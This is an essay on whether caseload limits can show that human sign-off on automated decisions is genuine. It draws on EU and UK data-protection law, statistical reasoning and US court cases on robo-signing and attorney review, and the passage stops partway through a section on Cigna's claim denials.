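# Reviewer caseload limits as a test of whether human sign-off on automated decisions is genuine

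## Nominal human sign-off and why the law cares about it

Many organisations let software make or recommend decisions about people and then have an employee approve the result. In a typical case, a program at a benefits office compares a claimant's declared income with tax records, computes a score and recommends refusal. An employee sees the recommendation on screen and clicks "approve". The claimant gets a letter, and the office's records name the employee as the decision-maker but don't show whether the employee read the file.

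A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of a decision that a machine made or recommended. It is nominal if the reviewer gave it without any examination that could have changed the outcome. Review is genuine if the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. A decision with a nominal sign-off may still be correct, but if the machine was wrong, the reviewer had no chance of catching the error.

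A reviewer's caseload can make it hard to believe that the review is genuine. Suppose the office's software issues 3,000 recommendations a day, and two employees, each working seven hours at the screen, approve them all. They have about 17 seconds per case. Whether this arithmetic should count as evidence about the review, and how strong that evidence is, depends first on the purpose the employee is meant to serve under the law.

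### How a person's role changes the legal position

Rules against leaving decisions about people entirely to machines predate current AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces them to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive made this a general right in 1995, and since 2018 the right has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person, such as refusing a social benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision without a human if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract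 or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. European regulators read the article as prohibiting such decisions in all other cases.

The employee's click therefore has legal value. Article 22 does not apply to a decision with meaningful human intervention, according to *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), a release from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The organisation then needs no exception and does not have to provide the safeguards that come with one.

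In August 2026 the same regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). If nominal sign-off met that requirement, a company could have one employee approve every decision, which would cost far less than a staff of reviewers.

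European regulators have said since 2017 that nominal human sign-off does not take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", they wrote in guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice tightened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, about a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when the bank using it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even if a person is involved later.

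The GDPR's wording may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The United Kingdom has kept the concept of a solely automated decision but loosened the rules on it. Since February 5, 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now take significant decisions that way, with restrictions, above all for sensitive data such as health records. They must also provide safeguards. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, published by the UK regulator, the ICO, lists these as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British benefits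 office that relies on nominal sign-off is mostly avoiding these duties, while an EU office that does the same may be breaking a prohibition.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so an organisation cannot escape the rule by adding a person. The oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Colorado's privacy rules and the EU's Platform Work Directive also attach consequences to human involvement.

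Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, put the contrast between the two EU laws in causal terms. A mandatory sign-off is "a gate, however routine", because no refusal goes out without the click. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in that position. The oversight in Article 14 is closer to a switch, where the system runs by default and a person must be prepared and able to stop or correct it. Baum and Laux add that occupying the right position is usually necessary for real oversight but never sufficient. The employee in the benefits office is causally necessary for every refusal but may have no influence on which claims the office refuses.

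### What regulators expect of the reviewer

Regulators give overlapping lists of what makes human involvement meaningful. The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, says the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO wants this for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have had no human involvement.

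The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also wants reviewers to be able to consider facts that the algorithm didn't have. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a practical approach to human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) and offers no legal interpretation. It borrows four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give the operator a means of intervening, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which means actually trying to protect the people affected by the decision. The EDPS also lists sufficient time for review among the measures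 organisations should take.

Genuine human review depends mostly on the reviewer's authority, competence, information and time. An organisation can write authority into a job description and competence into a training record, but an outsider will struggle to check either. Time is the only one of the four that can be measured in units, so an outsider can check it more easily by counting hours and cases.

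Regulators have been reluctant to specify how much time a review should take. Time is not among the ICO's five criteria, though the ICO has advised on caseloads elsewhere. The Dutch regulator holds that the less time an assessor has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It suggests that organisations ask how many assessments each person makes in a day and whether there is a daily minimum. But it names no figure because, it says, there is "no ideal time unit" and everything depends on context. In an example from the EDPS, an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

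### No time, no look, no way to see the error

Human sign-off may be nominal because the reviewer has no time to examine the decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories and so determined how much support each received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Smaller caseloads would have removed only the first of these obstacles.

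Other reviewers have time to examine cases but do not. The ICO describes an example in *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings on recruitment software. A tool marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed that their tools merely supported human decisions. The ICO links the manager's behaviour to high volumes of applications, so lack of time probably plays some part, but the manager evidently has time to read some applicants' answers.

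From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax office data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions. It could equally be called a shortage of time, since a volume target leaves less time for checking. Halving the caseload would have given staff more time, but they would have had little reason to use it for checking if they were still rewarded for notices issued.

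Other reviewers examine a case and still miss the error, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with an AI system suggesting a classification for each. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. These specialists had examined the images themselves, so they were not simply approving suggestions without looking. The EDPS paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations accompanied by simple explanations lowered the accuracy of their choices too.

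The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further, structural problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot redo the computation and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A benefits clerk who sees a risk score built from hundreds of data points faces much the same problem whether they have a minute per case or an hour.

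Staffing figures are direct evidence only of whether reviewers have enough time. They may also be indirect evidence of automation bias, because time pressure can make that bias worse, as Cummings (2017), cited by the EDPS, argued for aviation. But a reviewer with enough time can still spend it on something else, or miss a mistake because the screen doesn't show it.

### The proposal to count cases

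An approval leaves the same record whether the employee studied the file or never opened it. The rate of agreement with the machine is also inconclusive. Police in Spain use software called VioGén to estimate how likely domestic violence is in a given case, and outside auditors found that officers went along with its advice 95% of the time. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. The idea is therefore to look at reviewers' capacity instead.

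A capacity ratio is the number of cases in a period divided by the number of reviewers, or reviewer hours, available for them. For the imaginary benefits office, it is 3,000 cases over 14 hours, or about 214 an hour. The proposal is to set a limit on this ratio and treat compliance as evidence that the review was real and a breach as evidence that it was not. Plaintiffs suing the American health insurer Cigna already rely on a similar average in their arguments.

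The limit can take two forms. A caseload cap is a legal or contractual maximum on the cases one person may handle in a period. A minimum review time is the number of seconds or minutes that must pass before anyone may approve a case. Ten minutes per case works out to at most 42 cases in a seven-hour day, but a cap of 42 does not ensure that each case gets ten minutes. A reviewer can approve 41 cases in a few seconds each and spend the rest of the day on the last one. A minimum review time prevents this, but it also keeps easy cases open for as long as the minimum set for hard ones. An inspector can check a cap against case counts and staff rosters, but checking a minimum time requires software logs of how long each case stayed open on the reviewer's screen.

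Either form would be expensive for the office. Reviewing 3,000 recommendations a day at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or 72 employees where there are now two. Reviewing only a sample would cost less, but under the ICO's draft guidance the decisions outside the sample would still be solely automated. In the UK, the office could also stop claiming human involvement. For recruitment, the ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

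## What a ratio of cases to reviewers can prove

The suspicion that two employees cannot have examined 3,000 recommendations in a day rests on a short argument:

1. A genuine review of one case takes at least *t* minutes.
2. The firm's reviewers had *M* minutes for the work.
3. They signed off *N* cases.
4. So they genuinely reviewed at most *M* ÷ *t* cases.

If *M* ÷ *t* is smaller than *N*, at least some of the sign-offs were nominal. Naito (2026) writes the same limit as V × L ≤ C in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts and journals facing a flood of AI-assisted submissions. The volume of items (V) times the reviewer time each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewer time available (C). If it does, some items get no review or each gets a less thorough one. The arithmetic is hard to fault, so a dispute will be about the three inputs.

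### A worked example, and what each side would contest

A hypothetical insurer has twelve reviewers, who each work six hours a day and together sign off 9,000 decisions daily. That gives them 4,320 minutes in total, or 28.8 seconds a case. If a genuine review needs four minutes, they can review at most 1,080 cases a day, or 12%. Reviewing all 9,000 would take 36,000 minutes, a day's work for 100 reviewers. The real maximum is below 1,080, because signing off the other 7,920 cases also takes time. If signing off a case without reviewing it takes five seconds, the maximum drops to 911.

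This result applies to the day's cases as a whole. A customer whose claim the insurer refused can argue that a case drawn at random had at most a 12% chance of genuine review. But the reviewers may have spent their time on refusals or large claims, and they may have read this customer's file.

The insurer would mainly dispute the four-minute minimum, arguing that its cases are simple and its staff are experienced. It might also count overtime or the hours of assistants who prepared the files, and it might argue that the 9,000 sign-offs were really far fewer separate decisions. The customer would argue that six hours at work include meetings and breaks, and that four minutes may be too little for a disputed medical claim. The number of sign-offs is usually the easiest figure to establish because it comes from the insurer's own logs. The minimum time is the hardest, and most of the long argument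 over public defenders' caseloads has been about how to estimate it.

### Doctors with more than 168 hours in their week

Economists have disputed a calculation of this kind. In *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, Fang and Gong (2017) multiplied the number of each service that American doctors billed to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, by the time the service takes. By this calculation, 2,292 doctors billed for more than 100 hours a week in 2012, and 615 of them billed for more than the 168 hours in a week.

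Fang and Gong designed their method to err in the doctors' favour. When a service had several time estimates, they used the shortest. They counted only patients in traditional Medicare, who on average account for less than a third of a doctor's services. They also averaged the hours over a 51-week working year, so that a few unusually busy weeks would not put a doctor over the threshold.

Matsumoto disputed every premise in a 2020 comment published under the same title. Mistakes in the data and code had made the service times longer than the article claimed, and long times can flag doctors who are merely efficient. The errors in the service counts were more serious. Some doctors who handled only the follow-up after a cataract operation had entered the number of days, often 90, in the field for the number of services, and the method counted each day as a full operation. When several doctors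 each did part of a procedure, the data credited each of them with the whole procedure. Procedures done in one session also share preparation time. With corrected times and counts, estimated from a 5% sample of patients, the number of doctors above 100 hours fell from 2,614 to 975, and the number above 168 hours from 748 to 150.

Fang and Gong replied that correcting the data and coding errors did not change their qualitative findings. In the reply's online appendix, correcting the service times alone reduced the number of doctors above 100 hours by about 20%. They accepted that the public data could overcount services, but called Matsumoto's estimate of the overcount noisy and biased, and pointed out that a regulator would have better data than they had.

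Nobody works 168 hours a week, so the figures were impossible even for the doctors whom the corrections cleared, but in their cases the count was wrong. Counts of sign-offs could be wrong too. Concluding from an impossible ratio that reviewers didn't look requires knowing that each log entry is one case and that the person named in it is the only person who worked on it.

### Why a breach proves more than compliance

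If the premises are sound, showing that reviewers had too little time per case disproves the claim that they reviewed every case. If they had enough time, that proves only that they could have done so, since they may have used the time for something else or missed the error anyway. Ghanem (2026) writes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, that people who read the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer an independent check on it. Giving them more time then may not restore their independence.

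The Los Angeles County Superior Court sends up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases to its staff for manual review. A default judgment lets the creditor win because the debtor never responded, so nobody else is likely to point out a defect. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) divided the available attorney hours by the number of cases and got about four minutes per case. The files average 55 pages and must satisfy more than a dozen legal requirements. Trained law students in the study took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply a detailed set of guidelines to a case. At that pace, the court's attorneys would have had time for 28% of their caseload, but the students were also filling in a research form, and an attorney who has seen hundreds of these files may need much less time.

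The audit of results is stronger evidence. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and 10% should have ended in a smaller award. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests on the grounds studied, although six had the most serious kind of defect. This suggests that the four minutes were too short. It doesn't show that the attorneys never opened the files, since careful readers miss things too. Law students who had up to ten minutes a case and no AI assistance still accepted 3 of 11 cases with defects this serious.

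Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on the asymmetry. The following figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them for sign-off. Suppose that nominal and genuine review are equally likely at the outset, and that 60% of nominal reviewers break a caseload cap but only 5% of genuine ones do. Then:

- P(nominal | breach) = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%
- P(genuine | compliance) = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

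A breach multiplies the odds of nominal review by 12, while compliance multiplies the odds of genuine review by only about 2.4, because 40% of nominal reviewers also stay under the cap. How much a breach proves depends heavily on how common nominal review is. In an industry where only one reviewer in ten is nominal, a breach raises the probability of nominal review from 10% to 57%, which may justify an inspection but would be weak evidence for a penalty.

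The 5% may also be too low. Researchers in educational testing have spent nearly three decades trying to use logged response times to identify people who answer too quickly to have considered the question. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* describes errors as inevitable, because the times of engaged and disengaged people overlap. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine ways of setting the threshold and found misclassification rates of 8% to 16%, depending on the method and on whether the test-takers were Finnish speakers. Answering a vocabulary question is very different from reviewing an insurance file, so the rates don't carry over. But if 16% of genuine reviewers broke the cap, a breach would put the probability of nominal review at 79% instead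 of 92%.

### Caseload, workload and the trouble with averages

Caseload is the number of cases a person handles, and workload is the hours those cases require. Naito compares a patent application of three claims and ten pages to one of fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each adds one to an examiner's caseload. Case weights correct for this difference in difficulty by counting the harder application as more than one case. Naito proposes calculating them from features that anyone can count, such as claims and pages. No one has yet validated such a combined score against actual review times.

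An average review time is enough to show that the staff did not review every case. To put a ceiling on the number they did review, *t* has to be the time that the easiest cases need. Suppose half of the insurer's 9,000 cases need one minute and the other half need seven. The average is still four minutes, and full review still takes 36,000 minutes. But the twelve reviewers could have properly reviewed 4,320 of the easy cases, which is 48% of the total. The earlier calculation, which used the average, gave only 12%.

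A higher average time per case also does not show that most cases get a real review. If the insurer hired all 100 reviewers and its mean rose to four minutes, reviewers could still be approving 90% of cases in five seconds and spending 39 minutes on each of the rest. The median would be five seconds, and 8,100 people a day would still get a nominal sign-off.

The work may also be unevenly divided among the staff. If 20 of the 100 reviewers sign off 7,200 cases, they have one minute for each, while their 80 colleagues have 16 minutes for each of the remaining 1,800. The firm's ratio is still 90 cases per reviewer, but a cap of 90 per person would expose the 20, who handle 360 each. If the firm's ratio exceeds 90, however, at least one reviewer must have exceeded 90. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government,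 accordingly recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period.

A cap per person still doesn't limit how a reviewer divides the six hours among the 90 cases. A minimum review time does, because it applies to every case, but it guarantees only that each case stayed open that long. Naito instead proposes limiting the total hours spent reviewing. For example, an office might allow its examiners a combined 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished work over to the next. A hard case then delays the cases behind it, and nobody has to rush those cases to meet a daily total.

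### Easy cases, fast experts, batches and bursts

A firm that has broken a caseload limit will often say that its cases are trivial, and sometimes it will be right. In 1999 the US Department of Justice, in *Executive Office for Immigration Review; Board of Immigration Appeals*, allowed members of the board that hears immigration appeals to affirm some decisions alone, reasoning that in a significant number of appeals one person can reliably tell that the result was correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, two members each signed more than 50 cases on October 31, 2002, or nearly one every ten minutes over a nine-hour day without a break. The board's decisions that day ranged from simple questions of jurisdiction to complex asylum claims.

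Ten minutes may be plenty of time to review a question of jurisdiction. But in one asylum case, *Marwan Youssef Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003), a federal appeals court checked the file and found that the record of the hearing alone "could not be reviewed in ten minutes", though it upheld the board's procedure. The court in effect estimated *t* for a single case, which is more convincing than an average but hard to repeat for thousands of files. A firm that justifies its caseload by saying that many cases are easy should at least be able to show what share of them are.

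Experts are harder to account for, because *t* depends on who is reading. Researchers on testing protect fast thinkers by setting the threshold far below the typical time. One method, described in *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, treats an answer as a rapid guess only if it took less than, say, 10% or 20% of the average time for that question. If the average review at the insurer took four minutes, those thresholds would be 24 and 48 seconds. At 48 seconds per case, the twelve reviewers could have covered 5,400 of the 9,000 cases. At 24 seconds they could have covered them all, so the caseload would no longer disprove genuine review. A threshold low enough to protect every fast expert may therefore miss a firm that deserves suspicion. Still, the insurer would need twelve experts who could work that fast all day, and having one gifted reviewer does not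 make that plausible.

Good tools also shorten the time a genuine review takes. Worledge and colleagues gave some of their law students an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and cited the supporting passages. Review time fell by 25.9%, from roughly 49 seconds per requirement to 37, while accuracy rose by 6%. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had caught. A minimum time based on reviews done without the tool would wrongly count some of these reviews as too quick.

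The count is less informative when cases are identical. If 500 policyholders claim for the same cancelled flight and the only question is whether the policy covers strikes, a reviewer may spend an hour answering it once and then sign off all 500 claims in a minute. Matsumoto had the same difficulty with doctors who perform several procedures in one session, and counted each additional procedure as half, but had no measured times to check that fraction against. Treating a batch as one decision is reasonable if somebody has confirmed that the cases are alike. The machine's data alone can't confirm this. In the Dutch regulator's example, the warehouse worker looked like any other latecomer until a person learned of the dentist's appointment.

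Finally, a ratio can mislead because cases arrive, or leave, in bursts. The Justice Department objected to the newspaper's count because the date on a decision was the day the board mailed it, not necessarily the day a member decided it. The objection is fair in principle, but it may not have cleared the board, since members privately conceded that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day. If the insurer's 9,000 decisions were ten days' work released at once, its reviewers had 4.8 minutes per case, not 28.8 seconds. The period in the calculation has to match the period in which people did the reviewing. A longer period is safer for the firm, but it can hide frantic weeks by averaging them with quiet ones, as the yearly averages in the Medicare study did.

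The queue of waiting cases can help distinguish a temporary surge in cases from a shortage of staff. In Naito's model, unfinished work accumulates whenever the required review time exceeds the hours available. The backlog stays limited if the excess is temporary and grows without end if it is permanent. So if arrivals triple for a week, a department that was already busy with genuine reviews should fall behind. If it clears everything on time with the same staff and hours, the reviews probably got shorter. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to track the age of the queue alongside approvals per hour and dwell time, the time a case stays open on the reviewer's screen. When the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, they want the organisation to slow the system, pause its less important work or add reviewers.

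## Sign-off too fast to be real: cases in court

Since at least 1993, American courts and regulators have judged signatures from people who signed too many documents to have examined each one closely. Few of these disputes involved artificial intelligence, but in most of them software or junior staff had prepared the case, and someone with the required title approved it in minutes or seconds.

### Ten thousand foreclosure documents a month

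In December 2009 a lawyer defending a Florida foreclosure case questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who ran the unit that signed documents for the mortgage company GMAC. Stephan signed assignments, deeds and affidavits (sworn statements that courts accept as evidence). He estimated, in round numbers, that his team of 13 brought him 10,000 documents a month (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009). In a Maine case in June 2010 he put the figure at 6,000 to 8,000 and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

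If Stephan had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, he would have had about a minute for each of 10,000 documents. When the lawyer asked how long he spent on each one, he said it was "tough to say". The volume was suspicious but not conclusive, because a minute may be enough to compare a name and a sum with a record. His other answers were stronger evidence against him. He agreed that he did not sign from personal knowledge and that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. The team checked which company he was signing for, but it relied on outside lawyers, who had drafted the documents, for the accuracy of the information. The notary was not present when he signed.

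A Chase bank employee gave similar testimony in May 2010. She said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

GMAC suspended foreclosures in 23 states. In a statement that National Mortgage Professional published as *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), the company stressed that it began foreclosure only after many months of delinquency and after other remedies had failed. That may have been true of most borrowers, but it defends the foreclosures without answering the complaint that the person who swore to the facts had not checked them.

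Federal and state investigations followed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* recounts. In 2012 five mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company Ally Financial, agreed to a $25 billion settlement. More than $20 billion of it was relief for borrowers, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*.

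The settlement also required affidavits to rest on personal knowledge, which the signer could get by reviewing the company's records. The companies had to employ enough people and give them "reasonable time" to prepare, verify and sign documents. They could not pay employees or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste over care. The terms set no maximum number of documents per signer and no minimum time per document. The pay rule is probably more interesting for automated decisions, because it deals with reviewers who have enough time but would earn more by rushing.

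### What a lawyer's signature tells a debtor

Debt collection cases produced a more developed test. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to make false or misleading representations, including falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts have read this to mean that a lawyer who signs a collection letter must have had "meaningful attorney involvement" in the case. Without that involvement, the signature itself is a false statement, because it implies that a lawyer has considered the file and formed a professional judgment. The debtor therefore doesn't have to show that the debt is wrong.

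Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, traced how this rule developed. In the leading case, *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher. The plaintiff's letter demanded $9.42 and carried a copy of the signature of the agency's general counsel, who had approved the form letter and the computer procedure but had never seen the debtor's file. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the letter was misleading. The speed of review was not an issue because the lawyer had spent no time on the case.

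*Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002) was a harder case because the lawyer had done some review himself. A creditor sent him data on its debtors, his office's computers checked the data against lists such as recent bankruptcies, and he looked over nearly all the printouts, perhaps for a few seconds each. The Seventh Circuit, an appeals court in Chicago, wrote that the brevity of the review "lays bare its cursory nature". It also relied on the fact that he looked for errors in the data but did not assess whether the debts were valid or choose who would receive a letter.

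In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a New York judge found it compelling that two partners had handled at least 211 collection letters on the day they approved the one sent to the plaintiff. But she held that their failure to obtain and read the client's file was enough for liability, regardless of how many letters they handled that day.

### Four seconds

McNulty had to apply these precedents to a lawsuit. On behalf of Midland Funding, which had bought the debt, the law firm Pressler and Pressler had sued Daniel Bock in New Jersey over $8,021.57 in credit card debt. Midland sent the data electronically. Software checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt and whether his address was valid, and several teams that included no lawyers checked the data again and generated a complaint from a form.

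The draft then went to Ralph Gulko, the one lawyer who approved such complaints for New Jersey. He had the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the account on the other, with any warnings from the earlier checks. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature. He handled 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On October 20, 2011, he reviewed 673, approved 663 and rejected 10. According to the computer log, he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

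Bock's lawyers originally alleged that Gulko signed so many complaints that it was physically impossible or highly improbable that he had read this one. That would have been difficult to prove, because 673 complaints in an eight-hour day leave about 43 seconds for each, and the complaint against Bock was one page long. The log made the argument unnecessary, because it showed that Gulko had spent less than a tenth of that time on Bock's complaint. A capacity ratio calculated from the day's count would have given a correct upper limit on his average review time, but it would have greatly overestimated the time he spent on this complaint.

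Gulko had the authority to stop a lawsuit and used it in 10 of the day's cases (1.5%). But he looked beyond the summary only if something in it was incomplete or caught his interest, so the rejections show that he responded to visible problems but reveal little about how he treated files that looked normal.

Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that its forms and software were good enough for them. It also argued that it had not lent its letterhead to a collection agency, as some firms in earlier cases had, and that the complaint against Bock contained nothing false. McNulty agreed that there was nothing wrong with automation, but he considered the accuracy of the complaint irrelevant, because the misrepresentation was the implied claim that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. He held that a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted it or carefully reviewed it,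 and must have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it.

The judge wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it", and called it an "inescapable inference" from the four seconds that no inquiry took place. He also gave a second ground. Neither Gulko, nor anyone else at the firm, nor its software had ever checked Bock's credit card agreement or the contract that transferred the debt to Midland, even though the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the debt.

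The appeals court did not discuss whether four seconds was enough time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, supported Bock and argued that it was too little "under any conceivable standard", according to insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*. But while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury to sue, even if a defendant has broken a statute. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) wrote for the appeals court and sent the case back to determine whether Bock had such an injury.

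In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, McNulty (2017) found that Bock had standing to sue and reinstated the judgment. Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor observed in *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) that the question of what counts as meaningful attorney involvement was still unanswered.

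### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

The CFPB had no record of how long lawyers spent on each suit when it sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, so it relied on the number of suits. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm employed between 8 and 16 lawyers at any time and filed more than 350,000 collection suits in Georgia from 2009 through 2013. One lawyer signed about 138,000 of them in the first two years, or some 1,300 a week. Support staff decided whom to sue, calculated the sums and drafted the papers. The lawyers allegedly checked spelling and grammar, and the firm expected them to spend no more than a minute on each suit.

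Hanna denied the allegations. It argued that the CFPB had no power over the practice of law and that federal law does not require "meaningful attorney involvement", as the Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *Hanna Law Firm Moves to Dismiss CFPB Complaint* (2014). It also invoked its constitutional right to bring cases to court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia let the case proceed in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2015). It calculated that a lawyer who did nothing but review the 1,300 suits a week, eight hours a day, five days a week, without a vacation, would have "less than a minute" for each. The correct figure is about 1.8 minutes, since forty hours are 2,400 minutes. The mistake probably made no difference, because the CFPB had separately alleged the one-minute expectation and the court had to accept its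 allegations as true at that stage. But the court's figure was too low by almost half, and people tend to repeat figures like this one.

According to the complaint, Hanna also dropped more than 40,000 of the suits after serving them, and routinely did so when the consumer responded. Cases were almost four times more likely to be dismissed when the consumer had a lawyer. Many of the suits may have lacked adequate documents, or contested suits over small debts may not be worth a lawyer's time. The court noted that the CFPB had not alleged a reason.

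No court ever decided which it was. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016), the firm and its three partners agreed to pay $3.1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The order requires the responsible lawyer to do the following before suing:

- log into the consumer's account with software that records the access
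- review original account documents that show the consumer's name, the account number's last four digits and the amount claimed, along with the contract terms if the claim rests on a contract
- confirm by reliable methods that the debt is not too old to sue over, that bankruptcy hasn't discharged it, and that the consumer's identity and address are right
- certify that the lawsuit complies with the order.

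A debt buyer's lawyer must also have documents for every sale of the debt. The order sets no minimum review time and no cap on suits per lawyer. It specifies what a lawyer must look at, which is easier to justify than a number of minutes. But it does not specify how carefully the lawyer must read the documents, and a lawyer in a hurry could still open each one for a second. Pressler accepted almost identical terms from the CFPB later in 2016, also without admitting anything. The CFPB found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on a case and sometimes less than 30 seconds.

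In 2019 the CFPB proposed a safe harbour based on similar ideas. A law firm would have counted as compliant if a lawyer personally drafted or reviewed the court filing, reviewed the supporting information, and concluded that the facts and law supported the claim. This proposal set no minimum review time either. The CFPB left it out of the final debt collection rule in 2020, so collectors still have to infer the standard from court decisions and settlements.

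### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The figure is even lower in the dispute over the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas one minute per claim would have taken about 5,000 hours.

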